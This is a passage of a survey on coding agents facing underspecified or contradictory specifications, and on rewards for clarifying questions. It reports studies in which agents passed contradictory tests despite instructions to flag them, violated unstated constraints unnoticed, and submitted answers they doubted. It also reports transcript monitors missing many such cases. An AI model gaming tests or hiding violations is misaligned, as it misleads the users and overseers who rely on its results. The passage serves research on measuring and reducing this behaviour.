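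Trinh and colleagues score the questions with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that target a blocker) and recall (the share of blockers resolved).

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of a task's five blockers has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent.

In the table, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. "Full information" means the agent had the answers to all the blockers from the start. All figures are percentages.

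| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
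| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The models could do most of the tasks when they had enough information, but they did not obtain it. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of 1.5 questions per software task, although each task had about 3.6 blockers. Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.7, but only about a quarter of its questions were relevant.

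The pass rates fall so far partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker in a task. Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent has a 60 percent chance of resolving each one. Its chance of resolving all four is about 13 percent, and its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is about 34 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had similar results on the database tasks, where it resolved 61 percent of the blockers and passed 39 percent of the tasks.

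The missing details in these tasks are also harder to guess than those in ordinary ones. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5 percent of the time without asking, and they rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could settle with a common default. In everyday work, an agent can guess many missing details correctly, so the table overstates how often failing to ask would ruin a program.

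Agents are getting better at this. GPT-5.5, which Trinh and colleagues added later, resolved 55 percent of the blockers in the software tasks. It passed 32 percent of those tasks, compared with 1.3 percent for GPT-5.4, and 27 percent of the database tasks.

Changing the setup around the model can also help. In the ConTRA comparison, the second-agent review from Edwards and Schuster's *Ask or Assume?* (2026) raised recall but lowered precision.

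Coding agents that notice a gap do not always ask about it. Trinh and colleagues sorted more than 3,600 failures by cause. Among them were 20 database failures in which Claude Opus 4.6, with nobody to ask, pursued the wrong objective or submitted an answer it had reason to doubt. In nine of the 20, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer.

### Unclear goals and unclear limits

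An unresolved blocker makes the agent fail in HiL-Bench, but in other tasks an agent can finish the work while breaking a rule. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these outcomes by giving tool-using agents 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs.

Each task has a full version and six underspecified ones. Three of the six each make one part of the request ambiguous, and the other three each omit one part. The parts are the goal (what to deliver), the context (which inputs and sources to use) and the constraints (what the agent may not do). For example, if the full request is to count the lines in a file, the version with an ambiguous goal is a request for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal names the file but not what to produce.

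Five models, each in four kinds of agent software, attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs. Completion means the agent produced the required result by the required steps. Compliance means it kept to the constraints of the full version. Success requires both. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
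| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Agents mostly failed to finish when the goal was unclear. When the constraints were unclear, they finished about as often as before but violated those constraints. A user who checked only the result would notice the unfinished work but miss the violations.

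The compliance rate of 4.7 percent is weak evidence of carelessness, because the grader enforced rules that Huang and colleagues had removed from the request. An agent could follow every instruction it had read and still fail. The rate of 46.6 percent for ambiguous constraints is better evidence, because those agents could see that a restriction existed. In a scheduling task, for instance, the instructions prohibited using clearly secret material but presented the tools that read user profiles as resources for the job. An agent unsure whether a profile counted as secret could have asked.

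Some of the failures to finish were reasonable, because the agent had stopped to ask a question. Questions received no reply, so these runs usually counted as incomplete. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the full version. This raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked questions in those runs.

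An agent without a goal gets stuck and so has a reason to ask, while one without a stated limit can carry on. The agents in UnderSpecBench likewise asked more about unclear objects but hardly more about dangerous actions.

The agent software made a large difference here too. Averaged over the six underspecified versions, agents asked a question in 26.6 percent of runs with the NullClaw software and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three. How often a model asks questions therefore means little unless the software stays the same.

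### Passing tests that contradict the description

ImpossibleBench measures how coding agents behave on contradictory tasks. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench problems. They made a one-off version of each, which changes one expected result, and a conflicting version, which adds a contradictory test. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that the altered tests failed both on the untouched project and with the original developers' fix.

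In the main experiments, the instructions told the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a flawed one. Any pass therefore violated the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent, and o3 passed 49 percent. Passes were much rarer on the short LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 percent of the one-off versions.

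On SWE-bench, models were more likely to pass the impossible version of a task when the original was easy, so difficulty does not seem to be the cause.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models passed the short problems. GPT-5 passed 92 percent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when told to implement the description and pass all the tests, but only 1 percent when told to stop and explain any flaw. The same change lowered o3's rate from more than 85 percent to 33 percent. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where replacing the strict prompt with a looser one raised GPT-5's rate from 54 to 66 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55 percent.

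The instruction to stop was hard to follow, however, because nothing the agent wrote would end the run. After each failed submission, the system showed the agent which tests had failed and had it continue, for up to ten submissions. Zhong and colleagues then let an agent that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's rate of illegitimate passes from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original, sound tasks fell relatively little.

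Much of the bad behaviour by GPT-5 and o3 came from a setup that gave them no way to act on a conflict they had found. Someone who tests an agent without such an option may blame the model for a fault in the test environment. Claude Opus 4.1's behaviour changed little when it had the option, so the option is not enough for every model.

An agent can have a low rate of illegitimate passes without reporting conflicts. If it makes ten honest attempts that all fail, it scores zero even if it never mentions the contradiction. Zhong and colleagues' main measure counts passes, so it cannot distinguish this agent from one that explains exactly which test is wrong.

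Some passes on the one-off tasks may also be legitimate, because an altered test does not always contradict the description. Biyani and Dvijotham found that 51 of the 349 tests in their set did not. If ImpossibleBench contained the same proportion and GPT-5 passed all of them, its pass rate on the rest would still be about 72 percent.

Newer models still have this problem. Biyani and Dvijotham report a rate of 81 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench. They do not give the prompt, the number of attempts or whether the agent could stop and flag the conflict, so the figure cannot be fairly compared with GPT-5's 76 percent. But it shows that a much more capable model can still pass most of these tasks when it should report them.

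Someone reading an agent's transcripts to catch this behaviour will probably miss some cases. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read transcripts of illegitimate passes. The models detected 86 to 89 percent of them on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks.

### Recognising a problem and responding to it

A grader has to score recognition and response separately to tell whether an agent missed a problem or saw it and carried on. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues did this in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), using tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark in which agents work at the command line. They altered sound tasks to create "blocked" ones that the agent should abandon. In one, the user wants eleven records recovered, but only five ever existed.

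For full credit, the agent had to identify the blocker, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the correct reason. The abandonment also had to come from the agent itself. In a separate test, the surrounding software wrote the abandonment notice automatically, and a naive grader would have credited the agent with 53 correct responses out of 64, even though it had made none of them.

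GPT-5.5 identified the blocker in 54 of the 64 tasks (84.4 percent) but earned full credit in only 26 (40.6 percent). In the other 28, it recognised the problem but did not respond correctly. The full-credit rate is uncertain because the sample is small, and two later evaluations of the starting setup on the same tasks gave 45 and 53 percent. In each evaluation, the agent missed full credit in about half the tasks.

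Better detection alone would therefore not fix the agent's behaviour. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues changed the prompts and the software around GPT-5.5 without retraining it. An automated search for changes that improved responses to blocked tasks raised the rate of full credit from 45 to 94 percent, but these figures come from the same tasks that guided the search.

The researchers ran the same kind of search on simulated customer-service tasks and held out other tasks for a final check. On the held-out tasks, full credit stayed at 25 percent, while the share of sound tasks that the agent completed fell from 59 to 28 percent. A second search, which also rewarded completing sound tasks, kept that share at 59 percent but raised full credit only to 31 percent, a gain of two tasks out of 32. Training an agent to give up only when it should may be harder than training it to give up.

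The agent was less likely to abandon a task when the blocker came to light only after it had started, for example when it opened an order that turned out to belong to someone else. With the setup from the second search, it abandoned 44 percent of the command-line tasks with late blockers, compared with 65 to 97 percent of those with problems visible earlier. Only nine command-line tasks had late blockers, but the customer-service tasks showed the same pattern.

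In the customer-service tasks, the researchers prompted the agent once, in neutral terms, to reconsider its judgement about whether a task was possible. After this prompt, 58 percent of its wrong judgements became correct, and 2.5 percent of its correct ones became wrong. Some of the improvement may come from evidence the agent gathered after the prompt.

### Why these results do not show whether agents confuse the two defects

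An agent can respond badly to a defective specification by missing the defect, or by mistaking an open choice for a conflict or the reverse. The benchmarks provide a lot of evidence about the first error but almost none about the second, because most of them accept the same response to open choices and conflicts.

In HumanEvalComm and HiL-Bench, the agent should respond to every defect by asking a question, whereas in *Agentic Self-Awareness* it should abandon the task. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues class both conflicting and insufficient requirements as "ambiguous", and an agent that chose a sensible reading and told the user about it would fail. AM-Bench has no contradictory versions of tasks, and ImpossibleBench has underspecified ones only by accident. AppWorld-UL separates underspecified tasks from infeasible ones, but the agent makes progress on both by writing to the simulated user.

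The labels are not always reliable. In one example that Trinh and colleagues call ambiguous, the screen must reflect every change to a default country, but it must also ignore certain later changes. These requirements contradict each other unless one is an exception to the other. The mislabeling does not matter in HiL-Bench, because the agent should ask in either case, but it would distort a measurement of how often agents confuse ambiguous specifications with impossible ones.

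A direct measurement would use versions of the same task that differ as little as possible, such as the three versions of the duplicates task below. Each description asks for a function that removes duplicates while keeping the order. Each version has one visible test with the input [1,2,2,3], and only the expected result differs.

| Result the test expects | Behaviours that remain | True kind | Fitting response |
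|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3] | drop every repeated value | complete | write the program |
| [1,2,3] | keep first copy; keep last copy | underspecified | ask which copy to keep, or choose one and say so |
| [3,2,1] | none | contradictory | report that the test conflicts with the order requirement |

An agent cannot tell these versions apart by the length of the description or the number of tests. The complete version also catches an agent that reports a conflict whenever its first program fails, since that program would probably keep one copy of each value and so fail.

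The builder has to verify each version of a task. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which pairs solvable coding tasks with blocked ones, sets a useful standard. It requires a demonstrated solution for every solvable task and an explicit reason, based on the task's constraints, for every blocked one. For an underspecified version, the builder should have at least two working programs that satisfy the whole specification but behave differently.

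Testing how agents respond to missing prerequisites requires a separate version of the task. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes one way to create such versions for agents that use a fixed set of tools. The researchers run several agents on a solvable task, find the tools that every successful run used, and remove them. This is good evidence that the task has become impossible, but not proof, because there may be another solution that none of the agents used. Checking what the remaining tools can do could strengthen the evidence.

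The grader then records the agent's response to each version in a table of true kind against response.

| True kind | Program without comment | Program with a stated assumption | Question about an open choice | Conflict report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | correct | imagined choice | needless question | false alarm |
| Underspecified | silent guess | correct | correct | choice mistaken for a conflict |
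| Contradictory | hidden violation | violation presented as a choice | conflict mistaken for a choice | correct |

The grader should sort messages by their content, not by whether they end in a question mark. For the version that expects [3,2,1], "Should I follow the test or keep the original order?" is a conflict report, because it names the two requirements that clash. "Should I keep the first copy or the last?" is a mistake, because neither answer would let the program pass. A message that only says "I cannot complete this task" belongs in a separate column. As *V³AST-Bench* points out, stopping does not by itself show whether the agent reasoned about the problem, refused by reflex or ran into another obstacle.

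Suppose two agents each attempt 100 underspecified and 100 contradictory tasks, with these invented results:

| Agent and true kind | Program without comment | Question about an open choice | Conflict report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, underspecified | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Agent A, contradictory | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Agent B, underspecified | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| Agent B, contradictory | 20 | 75 | 5 |

Both agents would score 80 percent on a benchmark that gives credit for any message to the user. But Agent A usually distinguishes ambiguous tasks from contradictory ones, while Agent B responds to both in the same way. Agent B's questions about contradictory tasks would waste the user's time, because no answer could make those tasks possible.

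Matched versions also allow a stricter score, which counts a task only if the agent responds correctly to all three versions. An agent that always wrote a program without comment, always asked for clarification, or always reported a conflict would score zero.

HiL-Bench could supply part of this measurement without new runs. Its software tasks contain 167 blockers labelled as contradictions and 366 labelled as missing or ambiguous information, and the simulated user already matches each question to a blocker. After correcting the labels, graders could use the recorded questions to count how often an agent named both sides of a contradiction and how often it treated the contradiction as a missing detail.

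## Rewarding clarifying questions when a program stands in for the user

An agent learns to ask questions only if asking raises its reward. Some developers instead remove unclear tasks from training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team filtered out tasks with vague instructions or mismatched tests. Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on two SWE-bench variants than training on the unfiltered ones, and similar results on a third. Filtering makes the reward more reliable, but the agent never practises on unclear specifications.

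To practise asking clarifying questions, an agent needs answers, and people cannot reply to every attempt in a training run. Builders usually take a complete task, hide part of it from the agent, and give the hidden part to a program, which uses it to answer the agent's questions or to grade them.

For the duplicates task, the original request might read "remove duplicates while keeping the order, and keep one copy of each value". The builder removes the last clause and stores it. If the agent asks whether a repeated value should appear once or not at all, the program replies with the stored clause. The original tests still work because the full request has a known solution.

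### HiL-Bench: an answer for each question that finds a gap

Trinh and colleagues used HiL-Bench to train a model as well as to test existing ones. A registry lists each blocker with a description of the gap, the exact answer and several sample questions. The judge, a frozen copy of Llama 3.3 70B that training never changes, matches the agent's questions to these entries. A vague question gets no answer, and a question that covers several gaps gets the answer to only one.

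Ask-F1, the balance of relevant questions and resolved blockers, gives a single number at the end of a task, which says little about which question helped. Trinh and colleagues therefore split the reward into two parts:

each question: +0.3 if it targets a registered blocker, −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a resolved one

end of the task: blockers found ÷ blockers in the task

The total reward is the sum of both parts. Passing the tests earns no reward. The table shows the calculation for a task with four blockers.

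| Questions asked | Blockers found | Reward for questions | Reward at the end | Total | Ask-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 100 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 30 | 4 | −1.4 | 1 | −0.4 | 24 |

An agent that finds one of four blockers with one question has the same Ask-F1 as an agent that finds all four with 16 questions, but the second earns almost twice the reward. Finding a new blocker is worth 0.55 here, so another question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15 percent chance of finding one. The reward therefore encourages agents to ask too many questions, though an agent that asks 30 still earns less than one that asks none. This is a reasonable starting point for models that ask too few.

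Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in two separate runs. One used 120 database tasks and the other 120 software tasks, and each domain had 30 further tasks for testing. The results chart in *HiL Bench*, Scale AI's copy of the paper, gives these percentages for models tested on the kind of task they trained on:

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Passed before | Passed after |
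|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18 | 46 | 4 | 21 |
| Software | 11 | 24 | 1 | 7 |

The model passed more tasks even though the reward didn't depend on the tests, so it was using at least some of the answers. But with only 30 test tasks, the rise from 1 to 7 percent on the software tasks amounts to about two tasks.

Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. After training on software tasks alone, the model appears from the chart to have reached an Ask-F1 of about 30 percent and a pass rate of about 12 percent on the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. A simpler explanation is that it learned to ask a few specific questions every time. This could raise its scores in both domains because every HiL-Bench task has three to five blockers and the same judge answers the questions. Adding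 complete tasks, where the model should ask nothing, would help separate the two explanations.

The paper does not report training results by type of blocker, so it does not show whether the model got better at handling contradictions. Training also covered only contradictions that someone could resolve, because every blocker must have exactly one correct answer. In one software task, one requirement is to show only the strongest confidence rating for each security vulnerability, and another is to preserve every rating. An agent that asks about the conflict learns which requirement prevails and can finish the work.

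### CLARITI: four scores and no conversation

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model, CLARITI, that reads a shortened GitHub issue and writes a set of questions about it, but does not write the program. During training, a language model grades the questions by comparing them with the shortened and full versions of the issue, so nobody answers them and a coding agent does not have to run for every set.

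The grader, Qwen3-32B, gives each set four scores in order:

1. **Non-redundancy** = 1 − (redundant questions ÷ all questions). A question is redundant if the shortened issue already answers it.
2. **Diversity** = 1 − (similar questions ÷ all questions). The grader looks for repetition within the set and for questions that resemble those the model recently asked about other issues.
3. **Answerability** = answerable questions ÷ all questions. A question is answerable if the full issue contains the answer.
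4. **Relevance** = the average weight of the questions, where the weight depends on the kind of information each one requests.

The reward is the average of the four scores. If a set scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity, it gets zero for all the later scores.

The order matters because a redundant question is easy to answer from the full issue. Without the first check, a model could be told that a build fails with exit code 1, ask for the exit code, and get credit for an answerable question.

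The relevance weights come from a separate experiment in which a coding agent attempted 700 shortened issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the factors behind it, to estimate how strongly each kind of information was associated with success. Error information, such as an error message, has the highest weight at 0.340, followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.184), software versions (0.163), steps to reproduce the problem (0.143), expected behaviour (0.105) and external references (0.065).

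Suppose the model writes four questions about a crash. The issue already answers one of them, which gives a score of 0.75. None resembles another, which gives 1, and the full issue answers two, which gives 0.5. Two questions ask about the error and two about software versions, which gives about 0.25. The reward is therefore about 0.63.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how often each kind of information is missing. In its table, error information was missing from 65 percent of 112 badly underspecified issues and expected behaviour from 33 percent, but the text swaps the two figures. The paper then argues that the most commonly missing information is not the most useful. If the table is right, error information is both the most commonly missing and the most useful, so that argument loses its main example. The weights do not depend on these frequencies, but they are still uncertain because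 the confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is only a tendency.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 example sets of questions and then used GRPO with 1,000 further issues. To test the questions, they had GPT-5 answer them from the full issue and gave the answers to a separate coding agent. The table gives the results on 250 shortened issues.

| Source of questions | Issues solved (%) | Answerable questions (%) | Questions per issue |
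|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | none | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 33.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 37.3 | 3.0 |
| None, but the agent sees the full issue | 41.6 | none | 0 |

CLARITI closed three quarters of the performance gap between the shortened and full issues. Its lead over GPT-5 is only three issues out of 250, so the more convincing result is that it did about as well with 41 percent fewer questions. It also requested error information more often, in 26 percent of its questions compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's.

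The researchers then removed parts of the training. When they kept the example questions but dropped reinforcement learning, the coding agent solved 24.2 percent of issues. It solved 32.0 percent without the relevance score and 24.4 percent without the answerability score, the latter barely more than with no questions.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues infer that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by cluttering its context, but the figures do not fit this explanation well. Removing the answerability score lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37.3 to 34.1 percent. GPT-5 nano had a similar share and still helped the agent solve 29.6 percent of issues, while the model trained only on examples had a higher share, 38.2 percent, but helped it solve far fewer. The answerability score clearly mattered in training, but something other than the share of answerable questions must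 explain much of its effect.

CLARITI's reward also doesn't measure how many of the gaps the questions cover, as recall would. Each score is an average over the questions the model asked, so one excellent question scores as high as several that cover every gap. If the model asks nothing, the first three formulas divide zero by zero. On one issue, CLARITI asked no questions while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones. The researchers think this restraint was a by-product of penalizing bad questions. A builder who wants an agent to recognise complete tasks should explicitly score the choice to ask nothing.

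### CLEAT: the difference an answer makes

A question can be relevant and answerable without changing the result. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but does not help the agent choose, whereas asking about an arrival deadline does help.

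CLEAT measures the difference by running the same task in two ways. It pauses the agent partway through and copies the conversation. In some copies, it asks the user a particular question and gives the agent the answer. In others, the agent carries on by itself and can still ask questions of its own. The user's hidden goal is the same in every copy. The estimated value of the question is:

average result with the question − average result when the agent carries on

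The reward can include a penalty for each question to account for the user's time. Suppose a correct function earns 1 and the penalty is 0.1. If an agent gets the duplicates function right 60 percent of the time by itself and 95 percent of the time after asking which reading the user wants, asking raises its expected reward by 0.35 before the penalty. If training then teaches the agent to check how neighbouring functions treat repeated values, and it gets the function right 90 percent of the time by itself, asking adds only 0.05. This is less than the penalty, so the agent should stop asking.

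The value of a question changes as the agent improves, so CLEAT trains two models together. A small controller learns to predict the value of each possible question, and the agent learns from the results. The agent's advantage for each attempt is the result minus the average result of carrying on without asking, whereas GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group. The controller also selects which questions to test next. In use, it asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and otherwise lets the agent carry on.

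With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings across four benchmarks. On travel planning, it scored 63.7 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for the best alternative and 42.3 percent for ordinary GRPO. The trained agent still scored 59.5 percent without the controller, so most of the improvement came from the agent itself. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they tried. This supports re-estimating the value of questions as the agent changes.

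None of the benchmarks involves coding, and using CLEAT for coding tasks would take a lot of computation. Each comparison needs several complete attempts from the same point, and one attempt at a software task can take many steps. The method also draws its questions from a fixed list of possible topics, which is easier to write for travel bookings than for an unfamiliar project.

One benchmark includes requests based on false premises, which are a little like impossible tasks because the agent has to challenge something the user said. CLEAT's accuracy there was 61.3 percent, compared with 60.2 percent for the best alternative, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. CLEAT cleared up every false premise in only about half the tasks.

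### How agents exploit the stand-in

The simplest way to exploit these rewards is to ask many questions and hope that some earn credit. HiL-Bench penalizes each miss, and bad questions in a set lower CLARITI's averages. CLEAT discourages unnecessary questions only if the result includes a penalty for asking or the questions use up a limited number of turns.

A model may also learn a few questions that work for almost any task. After learning from examples, CLARITI's model often used templates, such as asking for software versions, without adapting them to the issue. The diversity score penalizes this, but it may also penalize good questions. For example, "What is the full error message?" suits many bug reports and asks for the kind of information with the highest weight. A safer rule would penalize a repeated question only when the answer would not help with the current task.

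Other questions may score better with the grader than they would with a user. In HiL-Bench, the same Llama model judged questions during training and testing, so some of the gain in Ask-F1 could come from learning what that model accepts. Measured against human labels, the judge rejected about 9 percent of valid questions, which would then be penalized. The rise in passed tasks shows that the trained model improved at more than getting questions accepted, though the judge also controlled which answers it received. Vijayvargiya and colleagues guarded against this problem by grading the test questions with GPT-5 and testing on projects not used in training.

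Grading against a registry can also penalize a good question because nobody hid the answer. Suppose the original duplicates request says to keep one copy of each value but not which one, and the builder hides the phrase about one copy. An agent that asks whether to keep the first or last copy has found a real ambiguity in the original request. HiL-Bench's judge would mark the question irrelevant, and CLARITI's grader would mark it unanswerable. Builders can reduce such errors by checking for choices that change the program, as ConTRA does, and adding them to the registry before training.

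### Simulators that make mistakes or reveal too much

When the stand-in writes its own replies, they can be wrong. *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened. Its benchmark has 100 tasks adapted from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent gets an incomplete request, questions a simulated client that has the full requirements, and then builds the software without further help.

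A second language model, the supervisor, reviews each reply before the agent sees it. It checks that the reply is accurate, answers the question and does not reveal unrelated requirements. If it finds a problem, the client writes a new reply.

The supervisor asked for changes to 561 of 4,418 replies, or 13 percent. Of these, 46.0 percent (about 258) went from wrong to right and 2.9 percent (about 16) from right to wrong. Another 43.7 percent were right before and after, and 7.5 percent stayed wrong. Without review, the simulator would have given the agent several hundred wrong answers, each of which could lead to a penalty for following instructions. These figures cover only the replies that the supervisor sent back, so they do not show how many errors it missed.

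A simulator can also reveal too much. If an agent can ask "What are all the requirements?" and receive the whole specification, it will learn to do that every time. In SWE-Clar, the client must respond to such a request by asking which part of the work the agent means. The client must not reveal private tests, but it must give full details of an interface, such as its inputs and outputs, when the agent asks about it.

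With these rules, asking questions helped a great deal, but agents still failed to learn many requirements in full. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 percent of the tasks without asking questions, 49 percent after questioning the client and 75 percent when given the full requirements. Across the nine models tested, agents had obtained complete information about only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements, on average, by the end of the conversation. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, agents described it incorrectly 3 to 6 percent of the time. A reward that counts the answers an agent receives would miss those errors, so a trainer should also test the final program.

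Li and colleagues also compared asking before coding with asking throughout. Luna completed 49 percent of the tasks when it asked before coding, but only 26 percent when it could mix questions with coding. This is surprising because HiL-Bench agents found most blockers only by working on the task, although SWE-Clar agents can inspect the files and ask repeated questions before they start coding. Li and colleagues suggest that agents asking during coding may confuse old assumptions with new answers. A trainer who wants agents to ask during the work should therefore check that they revise code written before an answer arrived.

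Stand-ins may also have information that real users lack. CLARITI treats the full issue as a record of what the user knows, but someone who deleted an error message from a report may not be able to recover it. An agent trained with such a stand-in could learn to request precise details that many users cannot supply. A real user may also know things that never appeared in the issue.

### How closely simulated users match people

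Two studies compared simulated and real users on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents help customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) ran 165 tasks with 451 people and compared their behaviour with that of 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative than people, wrote in a more uniform style, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback when asked to judge the agents.

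In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested agents on τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the language model that played the user shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

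Both studies found that simulated users distort results, but they differ on the direction, since Seshadri and colleagues found that simulators sometimes make agents look worse. So no fixed correction would turn a score with simulated users into a score with real ones. Neither study covers coding. Developers answering technical questions may behave more like simulated users than shoppers do, but they may also be busy, answer half a question or misremember how the project works. A trainer can at least vary the model that plays the user, include some incomplete or mistaken replies, and keep a small test with real developers.

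### A user who always has an answer

Even with a perfectly realistic simulator, an agent may learn that asking can fix any defective specification if every training task comes from a solvable original. Restoring what the task's builder hid always makes the task solvable again. The agent sees many specifications with something missing and some with contradictions, but a good enough question resolves them all.

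On an impossible task, that habit could lead the agent to keep asking, or to treat an irrelevant reply as permission to proceed. The rewards give little reason to expect better behavior, but none of these studies tested whether training on repairable tasks makes agents worse at reporting impossible ones.

Suppose the duplicates task has the test that expects [3,2,1], the user needs both the test and the original order, and nobody can change either. A good agent would name the conflict and ask which requirement to drop. That is the most useful thing it could say, but HiL-Bench, CLARITI and CLEAT would all discourage it. HiL-Bench's registry cannot hold a blocker without an answer, so if the builder left this one out, the judge would call the question irrelevant and the agent would lose 0.1. CLARITI's grader would find no answer in the full issue and count the question as unanswerable. In CLEAT,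 the agent would fail the tests whether or not it asked, so the question would have a value of zero, or less if asking carried a penalty.

SWE-Clar's instructions come closest to handling this case. They require the client and supervisor to distinguish three situations: the client misspoke earlier, a specific exception limits a general rule, or two authoritative requirements cannot both hold. The client can correct its own mistake or explain the exception. If the requirements conflict, it must name both and may not invent a resolution. But the client's report of the conflict goes to the benchmark's maintainers, who are supposed to repair the task, and the coding agent never has to deal with the conflict.

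A simulator for training on contradictions should give that information when the agent asks for it. The reply should depend on what the simulated user knows and has the authority to decide. In the table, the agent has just said that a visible test conflicts with the description of the duplicates task. The test expects [3,2,1] in every row except the last, where it expects [1,3].

| The simulated user's position | Reply | What the agent should do |
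|---|---|---|
| The test prevails | "Follow the test. I want the list reversed." | write the program |
| The description prevails | "Keep the order. That test is out of date." | write the program and report the failing test |
| Both are binding | "I need both, and I can't change either." | send a conflict report |
| Someone else decides | "Another team owns that test. I can't say which is right." | report the conflict and who needs to decide |
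| There is no conflict | "I want repeated values gone completely, so [1,3] is right." | write the program |

The agent should not be able to predict the simulated user's reply from the task. If the reply never resolved a planted contradiction, the agent could give up without asking, and if it always did, the agent would never practise giving up. A builder can avoid both problems by using the same conflict several times with different replies.

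The simulator also has to avoid dropping a requirement just because the agent asks repeatedly, or the agent will learn to keep asking. A reply such as "I can't change either" has to be clearly different from "irrelevant question", because the first confirms that the agent found a real problem and the second suggests that it misunderstood the task.

Finally, the simulator should not mention the conflict before the agent does. If the agent asks whether to keep the first or last copy, the simulated user can truthfully say "the first" and leave the agent to notice that the task is still impossible.

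## Rewarding stated assumptions and conflict reports when no answer will come

Sometimes an agent in training has nobody to ask, not even a simulated user. The reward then has to be based on the program it delivers and the stated assumption or conflict report in its message. Ordinary hidden tests don't check the message and may reject a sound program.

### Tests that accept only one reading

Hidden tests usually come from the change that originally fixed the problem, so they can require details that the description doesn't specify. In one Django task, a date field crashes when a request contains a very large year. The only requirement in the description is to stop the crash, but the test requires the exact string "0-0-0". A fix fails the test if it returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates.

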